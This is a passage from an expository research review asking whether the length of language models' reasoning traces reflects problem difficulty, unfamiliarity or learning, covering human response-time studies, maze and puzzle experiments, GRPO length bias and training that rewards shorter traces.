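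Carrying is the most telling comparison because a sum that needs a carry isn't necessarily longer on the page. Carrying reliably slowed people when the sums were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B likewise wrote reliably longer traces for digit sums that needed a carry, while the smaller model did not. A fixed template for arithmetic answers would not produce this pattern, but this is only one contrast in one model.

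Harder problems do not always produce longer traces. According to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, DeepSeek-R1 writes about 300 more tokens when asked to square a number than when asked to add numbers and then square the result. A person would normally take longer over the second request, since it includes the first. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of DeepSeek's paper, reports that the model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, but still overthinks some simple questions.

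### Models trained to imitate traces

Vankov and colleagues suggest that trace length matches human response times because models imitate long solutions to hard problems. If so, a model trained directly on another model's traces should show the same match. Yueqing Hu and other colleagues tested such models in an earlier study. Hu and Wang report that the average correlation with human response times in that study was 0.64 for models trained by reinforcement learning and 0.34 for models trained to imitate their traces, even though the imitating models still wrote extended reasoning.

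This counts against imitation as the whole explanation, but imitation could still be part of it, since a correlation of 0.34 remained. Developers often use imitation to make smaller and cheaper models, so part of the drop could also reflect lower ability. In any case, a long trace from a model trained by imitation is weaker evidence that a problem is hard, and trace length may mean quite different things in two models whose traces look equally thoughtful.

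### Removing the effect of reading time

A longer problem takes people longer to read, and it may produce a longer trace simply because there is more to discuss. Hu and Wang correlated token counts with response times without controlling for problem length. Arthur controlled for it in a September 2026 study of abductive reasoning.

Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for evidence that doesn't settle the matter. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to pass something off as part of the act. The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance, and the correct answer is the phone. Arthur chose this kind of problem because its form doesn't reveal how hard it is. With syllogisms, by contrast, a model could learn that certain forms are hard and write more whenever it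 sees one, without any extra search.

The 120 participants each answered 40 of the 160 problems. Problem length had a correlation of 0.669 with response time, so a raw correlation between tokens and time would have been hard to interpret. Arthur therefore used partial correlation. The procedure is to predict response time from problem length, do the same for token counts, and correlate what is left over in each case. It asks whether a problem that took people longer than its length would suggest also drew a longer trace than its length would suggest. With $x$ for tokens, $y$ for response time and $z$ for problem length, the formula is

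$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose that tokens and response time had a raw correlation of 0.60, and that problem length had a correlation of 0.50 with tokens. Both numbers are invented, while the 0.669 is Arthur's. Then

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{0.60 - 0.50 \times 0.669}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.50^2)(1 - 0.669^2)}} = \frac{0.2655}{0.6437} \approx 0.41$$

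The squared correlation falls from 0.36 to 0.17, so more than half of the apparent match would have come from problem length.

Trace length still correlated with human response times after this correction in all seven reasoning models. The partial correlations ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33. GPT-OSS-120B's trace lengths explained about 35% of the variation in response times that was not due to noise. Model size made no obvious difference, and GPT-OSS-20B came second, ahead of models many times larger.

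DeepSeek-V3 has no reasoning training of this kind, but when it was told to think step by step, the length of its traces also matched human response times to some extent. Its partial correlation was 0.20, which was not significantly different from that of R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3. Some of the match may therefore come from ordinary language modelling, because a problem with two plausible answers gives any system that writes out its thoughts more to write about.

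People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. Human accuracy was 82.5% on the problems R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning and hadn't memorised the answers. But the official answer may be doubtful when people choose it less than half the time. Shared errors on such problems would show only that people and models read the story in the same way.

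Arthur's most useful result for other studies is that sampling several traces and averaging their lengths can strengthen the correlation. Arthur compared the eight models using one run of each with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. When GPT-OSS-20B instead sampled its tokens with some randomness, and Arthur averaged the lengths over 25 runs, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. For Qwen3-32B it rose from 0.23 to 0.32, and for R1 it rose slightly, but not significantly. The estimates needed 8 to 19 runs to settle, depending on the model. The length of a single trace evidently varies a good deal because of factors unrelated to the problem, which is another reason for caution about the length curve from one run of BAIT.

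### Longer on the same problem

All the correlations so far compare different problems, so they don't show what a longer trace means when the problem stays the same. For example, two solvers could both spend longer on hard puzzles than on easy ones, but when they make no progress on a hard puzzle, one gives up early while the other keeps going and still fails. Their average times per puzzle could still correlate well.

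In June 2026, Han-yu Wang separated these questions using data released by de Varda and colleagues. He uses "difficulty registration" for the tendency to spend longer on harder problems, and "deliberation allocation" for how a solver distributes further work after meeting a difficulty. To study allocation, he compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

On ARC puzzles, successful human attempts took about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas the models' failed attempts had traces about 26% longer than their successful ones. Intuitive reasoning showed the same pattern, although the human difference there was not statistically significant. Some people seem to have given up quickly on the ARC puzzles. The fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Failed model traces contained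 more hedging words, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful traces of similar length.

Relational reasoning was an exception. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups. In a joint analysis of the 58 problems they shared, failed model attempts were again longer. The direction changed because the joint analysis estimates how long each problem should take mostly from the human data, which are far more plentiful. Each model made only 5 to 8 errors on this task, so neither result is strong evidence.

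The comparison within one problem is limited because the released data contain only one attempt by each model at each problem, so Wang had to compare different models on the same puzzle. Models that failed a puzzle tended to write more than those that solved it, but this doesn't show that R1 would write more on its own failed attempts than on its successful ones. The human data have a similar limitation because they don't identify who made each attempt, and patient people may both take longer and succeed more often.

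Wang proposes randomly assigning different token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem, then measuring how often it succeeds at each budget. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra text isn't helping. Until someone runs this experiment, a long trace on a given problem may mean that the model is persisting usefully or that it is repeating itself without progress, as some of the maze players did.

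### Difficulty is not learning

On most of these tasks, trace length alone would predict better than chance which problems take people longer to solve. The prediction would be rough for any single problem, better when trace lengths are averaged over runs, and worse for a model trained to imitate traces. This gives some support to treating a long trace as a sign of difficulty, at least when one model works on many problems of the same kind.

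The comparison with human response times gives much less support to reading a shrinking trace as a sign of learning. These studies compare traces across different problems while the model's knowledge stays fixed. Inferring learning in games requires comparing traces on the same problem as the player's knowledge grows. Arthur's models answered the same problems up to 25 times, but each run started afresh, so nothing from one run could help with the next.

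Past learning may still have shaped the match between trace lengths and human response times. People and models have both had a great deal of practice at sums and probably much less at ARC puzzles, which may partly explain why response times and traces are both shorter for sums. But sums also take fewer steps, and a comparison between tasks can't separate the effect of practice from that of simplicity.

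To separate the effects of practice and difficulty, an experiment could teach people and models an invented arithmetic operation, then record response times and trace lengths as they practise the same sums. If both measures fell together, trace length would follow practice as well as difficulty. This wouldn't show whether the people or models had learned the rule, because people also get faster at repeated sums by remembering the answers. Testing that would require new sums that use the same operation.

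## Mazes and puzzles whose difficulty is known

A long trace from DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS may mean that the problem is difficult, taking many steps to solve, or that it is unfamiliar, because the model trained on few problems like it. These explanations are hard to separate because human response times are only a rough guide to how much work a problem takes, and outsiders don't know exactly which problems were in the training data. Difficult problems are probably often unfamiliar too, since easy ones make better textbook examples. An experimenter can separate difficulty from unfamiliarity by generating every problem with a program and training a small model from scratch, which makes it possible to know how much work each problem takes and everything the model trained on.

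### Counting the work in a maze

The best-studied case is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each free or a wall, in which the model has to find a path from a start cell to a goal cell. A* ("A star") is a classic search algorithm for this task. It scores each cell $n$ that it finds by adding the number of steps from the start, $g(n)$, to an estimate of the steps still to go, $h(n)$:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

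The estimate here is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. At each step it moves the open cell with the lowest score to the closed list and adds any free neighbours it hasn't already found to the open list. It stops when it moves the goal to the closed list.

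Researchers can make A* print a line for each operation, "create" when it adds a cell to the open list and "close" when it moves one to the closed list. The line gives the cell's two coordinates and then $g$ and $h$, each with a "c" in front. For a corridor of three cells, with the start at (1,1) and the goal at (3,1), the trace is:

```
close 1 1 c0 c2
create 2 1 c1 c1
close 2 1 c1 c1
create 3 1 c2 c0
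close 3 1 c2 c0
```

That makes three close operations and two create operations. The start cell needs no create line because it is on the open list from the beginning. At five tokens a line, the trace is 25 tokens long. A corridor has no wrong turns, but in a real maze A* also explores dead ends, which add lines to the trace. The length of the trace is therefore an exact count of the work A* does, although different mazes might be hard for a different algorithm.

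### A transformer that imitates A*

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a transformer of about 380 million parameters from random weights on 500,000 mazes, each with its A* trace and the shortest path. The model had no other training data. All the training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. On 1,000 new Wilson mazes, the model wrote an A*-style trace and then a correct path 80% of the time.

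On these familiar mazes, the model almost always wrote a longer trace when the true A* trace was longer. *Beyond Semantics*, a later paper from the same group, reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two lengths. The ordinary correlation was only 0.40, probably because a few of the model's traces were far too long, which hardly affects the ranking. On mazes in the style of Searchformer, an earlier project, with walls placed at random over 30% to 50% of the grid, both correlations were 0.02.

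The model solved 5 of 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal. On some of the easiest, it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. In the example that Palod and colleagues print, the goal is four steps away and A* needs 25 operations, or 125 tokens. The open area was 22 cells by 22, and A* creates and closes each cell at most once, so it could not have needed more than about 4,800 tokens on any of these grids.

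Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects a problem's distance from the training data and not the computation it requires.

### Does distance from the training data set the length?

The experiment is much stronger evidence that trace length doesn't track difficulty than that it tracks distance from the training set. A correlation between length and difficulty can disappear without length depending on distance instead. To show that distance predicts length, the researchers would have to score each maze for its distance from the training set and find that, among mazes requiring the same amount of work from A*, more distant ones drew longer traces. They only sorted mazes by the program that generated them. This sorting can't explain why trace lengths varied widely among the Searchformer-style mazes, which all came from the same program. Measuring distance is a bigger problem for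 large language models. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) gives the lack of an agreed measure of distance from a training distribution as one reason such questions are intractable on ordinary tasks.

The correlation also vanished on the Searchformer-style mazes, but the model solved none of them. All of those trace lengths therefore come from failed attempts, which may be of any length. A fairer test would use unfamiliar mazes that the model can still solve and measure trace length only on its successful attempts.

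Such mazes exist, and they suggest a more specific explanation than distance. Kruskal's algorithm and randomised depth-first search also produce mazes without loops, and the model solved 83% and 54% of those. It solved none of the Searchformer-style mazes or a set of cave-like ones, both of which contain loops. In a maze without loops, each cell can be reached in only one way, so a model could reproduce A* perfectly by creating every free neighbour except the cell it came from. In open space, the same shortcut would create the same cells repeatedly, and the trace could easily reach the limit. This is a guess, but researchers could check it with the program that *Beyond Semantics* uses to verify traces, which flags any attempt to close a cell twice.

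Another experiment in *Beyond Semantics* separates difficulty from unfamiliarity more clearly, though it measures accuracy rather than length. The researchers trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. It solved 68% of new mazes within that range and 73% of those below 1,000 tokens, but only 35% of those between 3,500 and 4,000 and 16% of those between 4,000 and 4,500. The easy mazes lay as far outside the training range as the hard ones, but accuracy fell only on the hard ones.

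Another reason not to apply the result to DeepSeek-R1 is that the maze model learned by imitation. Every training example had a trace of exactly the length A* produced, so the model learned to copy the right length on familiar mazes. Reinforcement learning on final answers sets no target for trace length, and models trained that way also matched human response times better than models trained to imitate them.

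Unfamiliarity can still lengthen traces. The better evidence comes from McCoy and colleagues' acronym task, where o1 was almost always right but still produced longer traces on the rare version, so failure can't explain the extra length.

### Traces from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* also tested whether the content of the traces matters, by pairing each training maze and its correct path with the A* trace of a different maze. A model trained on this shuffled data solved 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on correct traces and 10.0% for one trained on paths alone. When the training mazes were Searchformer-style, shuffling the traces raised accuracy on new mazes of that kind from 56.2% to 89.1%.

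In the shuffled data, the length of a trace gives no information about the maze it is paired with. Traces can therefore improve a model's answers even when their length is unrelated to difficulty.

Reinforcement learning did not make correct answers more likely to follow valid traces. After the researchers rewarded correct paths with the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the shuffled Wilson model reached 99.5% accuracy but still produced no valid traces. In the model trained on correct Searchformer-style traces, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct answers that followed a fully valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

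Kambhampati and colleagues build on these results in their position paper against calling traces "thinking". They suggest treating a trace as text that the model has learned to add to the prompt because it makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a reader can understand it. *Beyond Semantics* speculates that such text, and its length, may bring an unusual problem closer to familiar ones. If so, a long trace would be a sign of unfamiliarity. But the shuffled traces don't fit this idea well, since they helped even though their lengths were unrelated to a maze's familiarity or difficulty.

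One objection is that a model trained only on maze codes is a poor stand-in for one trained on much of the internet, where an argument usually supports its conclusion. The group repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, and found largely the same pattern, but it acknowledges that this test is harder to interpret because the pretraining data is unknown.

When the Wilson model with correct traces found a valid path on a familiar maze, its whole trace was valid 97.7% of the time, even though a single wrong line counted as a failure. The paper treats anything short of 100% as a sign that traces and answers are only loosely connected, which is a severe standard. Its considered position is milder. It holds that traces can have a meaning people can read but need not, so researchers have to check each model.

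### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested commercial reasoning models on puzzles of known difficulty, though without knowing the models' training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used four puzzles that could be enlarged without changing the rules. The Tower of Hanoi asks the solver to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time and never a larger disk onto a smaller one, which takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves for $n$ disks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacks of blocks. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and between DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each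 puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Token use rose with puzzle size until about the point where accuracy collapsed, then fell, even though the models mostly had plenty of their token budget left. This drop in token use was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

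This pattern makes it hard to infer difficulty from trace length, because beyond a certain size the harder puzzles drew shorter traces. The same token count could come from a puzzle the model found easy or from one it could not solve. The pattern is milder in programming contests. *ProBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models wrote about 60% more on medium problems than on easy ones, but only 15% more on hard problems than on medium ones. The best model solved 41% of the easy problems, under 3% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

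Size is also a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles. Claude made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi before its first error, but went wrong around the fourth move of a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, and they concede that nobody can rank puzzles by difficulty for a model without knowing its training data. They therefore compare only different sizes of the same puzzle. That helps, but the web presumably has fewer worked solutions for ten disks than for three, so difficulty and unfamiliarity still increase together.

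### Output limits and impossible crossings

Within days, Lawsen (2025) objected to the study in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. It points out that a list of Hanoi moves takes about 10 tokens per move, so twelve disks, which need 4,095 moves, take about 41,000 tokens, and thirteen take about 82,000, which is over the budget. Some models stopped partway and wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. The comment also points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the study had marked models down for not solving unsolvable puzzles. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small.

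Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and every Hanoi puzzle with more than 12 disks. They replied that the failures came too early for output limits to explain. In eight-disk Hanoi, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, and accuracy on River Crossing mostly collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable. Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well before the token limit, and suggests that models wrongly estimate how much they can write.

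*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested whether models fail at Tower of Hanoi because the answers are too long. It asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so answer length can't fully explain the failures.

A low error rate per move can produce what looks like a collapse in accuracy as puzzles get larger. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of a perfect solution is $0.99^{31}$, or 73%, with five disks, which take 31 moves. The chance falls to 28% with seven disks, 8% with eight and practically zero with ten. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that accuracy on a ten-disk puzzle with scrambled labels fell with the number of moves roughly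 as an error model of this general kind predicts, and attributes the collapse to accumulated errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

Accumulated errors don't explain why token use fell, however, because mistakes alone wouldn't make a model write less. A short trace could mean that the model gave up because it didn't understand the puzzle well enough to go on. It could also mean that the model recognised the pattern and didn't write out thousands of moves, in which case it may understand the puzzle well enough to write a program for it.

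The corrected River Crossing test gives more support to trace length as a measure of difficulty. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, with ten attempts at each. When the boat held four, Gemini solved the puzzle even for 100 pairs, which takes up to 200 moves, without a marked increase in tokens. Its token use peaked with four and five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of crossings are legal and where it failed most often. Published solutions for 100 pairs must also be rare, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the peak. The model wrote most when it had to search for a legal sequence, and needed few extra tokens to keep repeating a simple routine.

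### Results from 2026

Newer models still fail on large versions of such puzzles without tools. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models (among them GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small versions but dropped beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

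The paper interprets the sharp drop as a sign of brittle pattern matching, assuming that a model following a real algorithm would get worse gradually. But it also gives the same formula for accumulating errors and notes that this formula predicts a sharp collapse, which undermines the assumption. The paper also defines the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply, so even a gentle decline would have a threshold.

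Koplow and colleagues designed a task that comes closer to varying difficulty alone. Each problem contains a hidden rule made of many terms. A term is satisfied when three particular input bits are all 1, and a separate bit switches each term on or off. The output is 1 when an odd number of active terms are satisfied. The model receives the first $g$ terms and 32 new examples, and has to identify the next term from 220 possibilities. It must work out what the known terms contribute to each example and cancel it, so the work grows with $g$. The terms are random, so a model can't have memorised the answer for any $g$.

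Sol 5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 both ran at high reasoning effort. With 15 known terms, Sol 5.6 solved all ten problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved six. With 127, each solved 3 of 100, and with 255, Sol 5.6 solved one and Claude Opus 4.8 solved none. Both models could solve new problems of this type when $g$ was small, so novelty alone does not explain their failures. Counting their reasoning tokens at each depth would show how trace length changes with difficulty when familiarity changes little.

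Letting the models write and run code removed nearly all of the decline. With 255 known terms, Sol solved 44 of the 46 problems it answered, and Opus solved 49 of 50. In a follow-up with two small Qwen models, the researchers left a working program in the conversation but no longer let the model run it, and accuracy on the next step was at most 0.4%. Similarly, when Shojaee and colleagues put the Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it. A model can evidently be given the right method and still be unable to carry it out without running code, so failure on a large puzzle doesn't show that the model lacks the method.

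Tools also make trace length a less reliable measure of work. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and the programs that Lawsen collected would generate all of them without any appearing in a trace.

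## How trace length changes with training and practice

In most of the maze and puzzle tests, researchers varied the problems but not the model. They can also track a model through training, which changes its weights, or through practice, which usually changes only its input.

### Longer traces in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In the best-known case, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, traces grew as the model improved. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes this growth as an increase in "thinking time" that helped the model develop more sophisticated reasoning. DeepSeek toned down its humanlike descriptions of the model after comments from peer reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The published version still describes an "aha moment" when the model suddenly began to write "wait" much more often.

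R1-Zero got much better at hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5, its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while its accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. Memorised answers probably don't explain the gain, because the model went through its training questions only 1.6 times and DeepSeek removed training text that matched the test questions.

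The evidence that longer traces contained better reasoning is weaker. DeepSeek counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. This was a total count, so longer traces would have raised it even if the style of reasoning had stayed the same. The word "wait" is more informative because it was almost absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000. But the maximum output length doubled at about the same time, which may have contributed.

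Some of this style also predates reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The base model already wrote words like "Aha" and "wait" and went back to check its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but its reflective answers weren't necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI models, which may be where the style came from.

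### How the training formula can lengthen wrong answers

Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth in trace length may come from the training formula. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method that scores each output against the others in its group. In the version of GRPO that they analyse, the formula divides each output's advantage $A_i$ by its length in tokens, $|o_i|$. Leaving out a term that limits the size of each update, the push on each token is

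$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

In the earlier example of 16 answers with 4 right, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. Suppose one wrong answer is 500 tokens long and another is 5,000:

$$\frac{-0.58}{500} = -0.00116 \qquad\qquad \frac{-0.58}{5000} = -0.000116$$

Dividing by answer length means that training discourages each token of a wrong answer only a tenth as strongly when the answer is ten times as long. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making wrong answers longer. Without the division, every token in both wrong answers would be discouraged equally. For right answers, the division favors shorter ones. With an advantage of 1.73, each token of a 500-token answer gets ten times as much encouragement as each token of a 5,000-token answer.

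The effect on average length is less clear, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. In the example, the 4 right answers have a combined advantage of about 6.9 and the 12 wrong ones about −6.9, so the pressure to shorten right answers roughly offsets the pressure to lengthen wrong ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias as minor in GRPO for this reason, but more serious in a related method, GSPO. In a small test on 100 school mathematics questions in *R²PO* (2026), GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 tokens to 295 and left right ones at about 212. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also links the effect to wrong answers. Its models, trained with a simpler method, wrote longer outputs when they trained on both right and wrong answers than when they trained only on right ones.

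Liu and colleagues removed GRPO's division by length and its division by the standard deviation in the advantage, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a small Qwen model on competition mathematics with each method. Traces grew under both methods while the reward was rising, so the bias can't explain all of the growth. Under GRPO, traces kept growing after the gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter. Because the experiment changed two parts of the formula, it can't show how much of the difference came from removing the division by length. Even so, it gives a reason to distrust growth that continues after accuracy has stopped improving. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists Dr. GRPO among the fixes for GRPO.

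It is unclear whether this bias affected R1-Zero. The formula in DeepSeek's journal paper doesn't divide by length, but the code may. Liu and colleagues found this mismatch in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method. The choice of method can also affect length through how it handles drift from a reference model. In the supplement to the journal paper, DeepSeek explains that PPO penalises this drift at every token, which may keep outputs short. GRPO handles drift differently and may therefore let traces grow more, regardless of what the model has learned.

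### Traces that grow and then shrink

R1-Zero trained on a broad mix of problems, and its traces grew throughout. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (Singh, Singha and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) reports a different pattern in models trained on one kind of task. The researchers used reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions about code, on school mathematics, or on commonsense and logic questions. The reward depended only on the final answer. Traces first grew without any gain in accuracy, then kept growing as accuracy rose. They stopped growing when accuracy peaked, then shrank while accuracy stayed level. The paper reports that the trained models still performed well with their reasoning switched off.

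This resembles the shortening seen within a game, except that here the learning happens in the weights. The paper interprets it through the "four stages of competence", a popular account of skill learning. Beginners are first unaware of their mistakes, then become aware of them, then perform well with conscious effort, and eventually do so without it. On this view, a long trace is the model's conscious effort, and a shrinking trace shows that it has absorbed the skill.

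The share of correct traces fell as answers became more accurate, which complicates the four-stage account. If the model were learning a method by writing it out, its traces should presumably improve before they shrink. However, the researchers counted a trace as correct only if it contained no false statements and skipped no steps, so an expert who left out obvious steps would fail. The result would be a serious problem for the account if false statements became more common, but the paper doesn't separate them from missing steps.

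The results on other tasks are harder to reconcile with that account. When Singh and colleagues tested each model on the two kinds of task it hadn't trained on, its performance dropped rapidly once its traces began to shrink, and kept dropping with more training. People who master school arithmetic don't normally get worse at logic puzzles. The model may have lost some of its other abilities, or it may have kept them but carried over its shorter traces to tasks where it still needed long ones. Making it write longer traces on those tasks would help distinguish these possibilities, because its performance should recover only in the second case.

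The length bias could also produce this rise and fall. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that the bias lengthens outputs when most answers are wrong and shortens them when most are right. As its accuracy rose, a model would therefore write more at first and less later. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also predicts that traces will grow on hard training questions until the model can solve most of them. Singh and colleagues used GRPO, PPO and a third method, but don't say whether their code divided by length. The bias may be too weak to produce the whole curve, since its two effects largely cancel within a group. Still, apart from this bias, a reward based only on answers doesn't directly favor shorter traces, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with Dr. GRPO.

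The paper is also unclear about basic facts of the experiment. Its methods section lists DeepSeek-distill-7B, Phi-4-13B, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, but its results section lists DeepSeek-distill-23B, Phi-4-reasoning, GPT-4o and o4-mini. OpenAI hasn't released the weights of any of its models on either list, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers trained them on their own cluster. Training lasted 100 iterations, with an evaluation every 50, which would give only three measurements per run. The main graph combines several models and tasks, so it may look more detailed than the data for any one model.

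The claim that the models still give the right answers without a trace is hard to assess because the text gives no accuracy figures for it. Some of these models could probably answer many commonsense questions without a trace before training. The paper also doesn't say whether the test questions were new to the model, and a model that had memorised the answers could give them without a trace just as well as one that had learned the skill. Singh and colleagues themselves caution that a short trace doesn't guarantee that the model has internalised the task as a person would.

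### Training that rewards short traces

Shorter traces are even weaker evidence of learning when developers train for them. KAT-V1 (2025), a model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, learned to choose between reasoning first and answering directly. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptR1*, apply this idea at each stage of a longer task. Their model answers questions that require facts from several documents, alternating between reasoning and searching. At each reasoning stage, it can write a short marker and skip ahead. An answer's score $r$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well its words match those of the correct answer. The reward is

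$$R = \begin{cases} r\,(1 + 0.2\,s) & \text{if } r \geq 0.6 \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ rises from 0 to at most 1 as the model skips more stages. A perfect answer earns 1.0 with no skipping and up to 1.2 with skipping. An answer that scores 0.5 earns 0.5 either way.

The threshold of 0.6 guards against a problem that *EFRame* (2025) describes. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are wrong, but shorter ones get a tiny bonus. Their rewards then differ only by the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny difference into a full-sized advantage. Training would therefore encourage short wrong answers.

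AdaptR1 averaged 31 tokens of reasoning, compared with 102 for a model trained the same way but without the option to skip. Its average score was slightly higher, at 60.7 out of 100 compared with 59.3. On three of the six sets of questions, it skipped every reasoning stage and averaged exactly 10 tokens, presumably the length of the marker. It could evidently answer those questions without written reasoning, but the comparison model had learned to answer them about as well while still writing traces, so the short traces mainly reflect the bonus for skipping.

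The bonus can also make a model skip too much. On Musique, the hardest set, the score rose to about 0.4 in the first 20 training steps while the model wrote about 120 tokens of reasoning. Over the next 60 steps, the score peaked above 0.6 as reasoning fell to about 80 tokens. After step 90, reasoning fell further to about 60 tokens and the score dropped to about 0.45. Someone who tracked only the token count could have missed the drop in score, because the count fell in both periods.

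The amount of skipping also varied erratically with how the researchers divided the bonus between the first reasoning stage and later ones. On Musique, the model always skipped the first stage when that stage's weight was 0.6 or 0.8, but never when it was 0.7. The questions were the same each time, so a missing trace at that stage is weak evidence of how hard the stage was. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to such settings and may be unstable in training.

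### Practice without a change in weights

In *Can Past Experience Accelerate LLM Reasoning?*, Pan and Zhao (2025) tested whether a model can reason more briefly after practice alone. From each of ten competition mathematics problems, they made sets of 20 questions at four levels of similarity: exact repeats, reworded versions with the same numbers, versions with different numbers, and different problems that drew on the same knowledge.

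The model worked through each set in order, using one of five kinds of memory. One kind updated the model's weights after each good answer. The other four changed only the prompt, by adding up to three earlier questions with their answers or written lessons from earlier work. The researchers tested each kind of memory with four ways of reasoning at each of the four levels of similarity, for 80 combinations.

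Memory reduced the amount of reasoning in 64 of the 80 combinations, by up to 56%. However, only 20 combinations used long traces. In the others, Pan and Zhao counted the answers the model tried or the steps it explored in a search tree, and the 56% reduction came from tree search. Finding a good answer sooner lowers these counts even if the model writes just as much on each attempt. For long traces, they found no kind of memory that significantly reduced the token count.

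That negative result is only weak evidence that practice doesn't shorten traces. The researchers used a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's traces, and they limited each answer to 3,500 tokens. If practice had cut a trace from 6,000 tokens to 4,000, they would have recorded both lengths as 3,500.

The savings in computation depended on new questions closely resembling earlier ones, and averaged 16.0% for exact repeats and 15.4% for reworded questions. When the questions shared only the underlying knowledge, some kinds of memory increased computation and lowered accuracy. Earlier questions with their answers reduced computation by 27.4% on average, while the three kinds of written lesson reduced it by between 3.6% and 8.8%. This suggests that the models gained more from examples they could copy or adapt than from general advice. The most effective lessons were those that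 the model kept revising, which contained fewer details of particular problems.

In *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave models a much larger store of experience by using a language model to turn past solutions into short "skill cards", which describe when a method applies, what to do and which mistakes to avoid. The mathematics cards drew on 93,000 problems. For each new problem, a search program added the most relevant card to the prompt. On 10,000 other mathematics problems, the cards appeared to shorten output by 18.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and 59.1% for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8, with almost no loss of accuracy.

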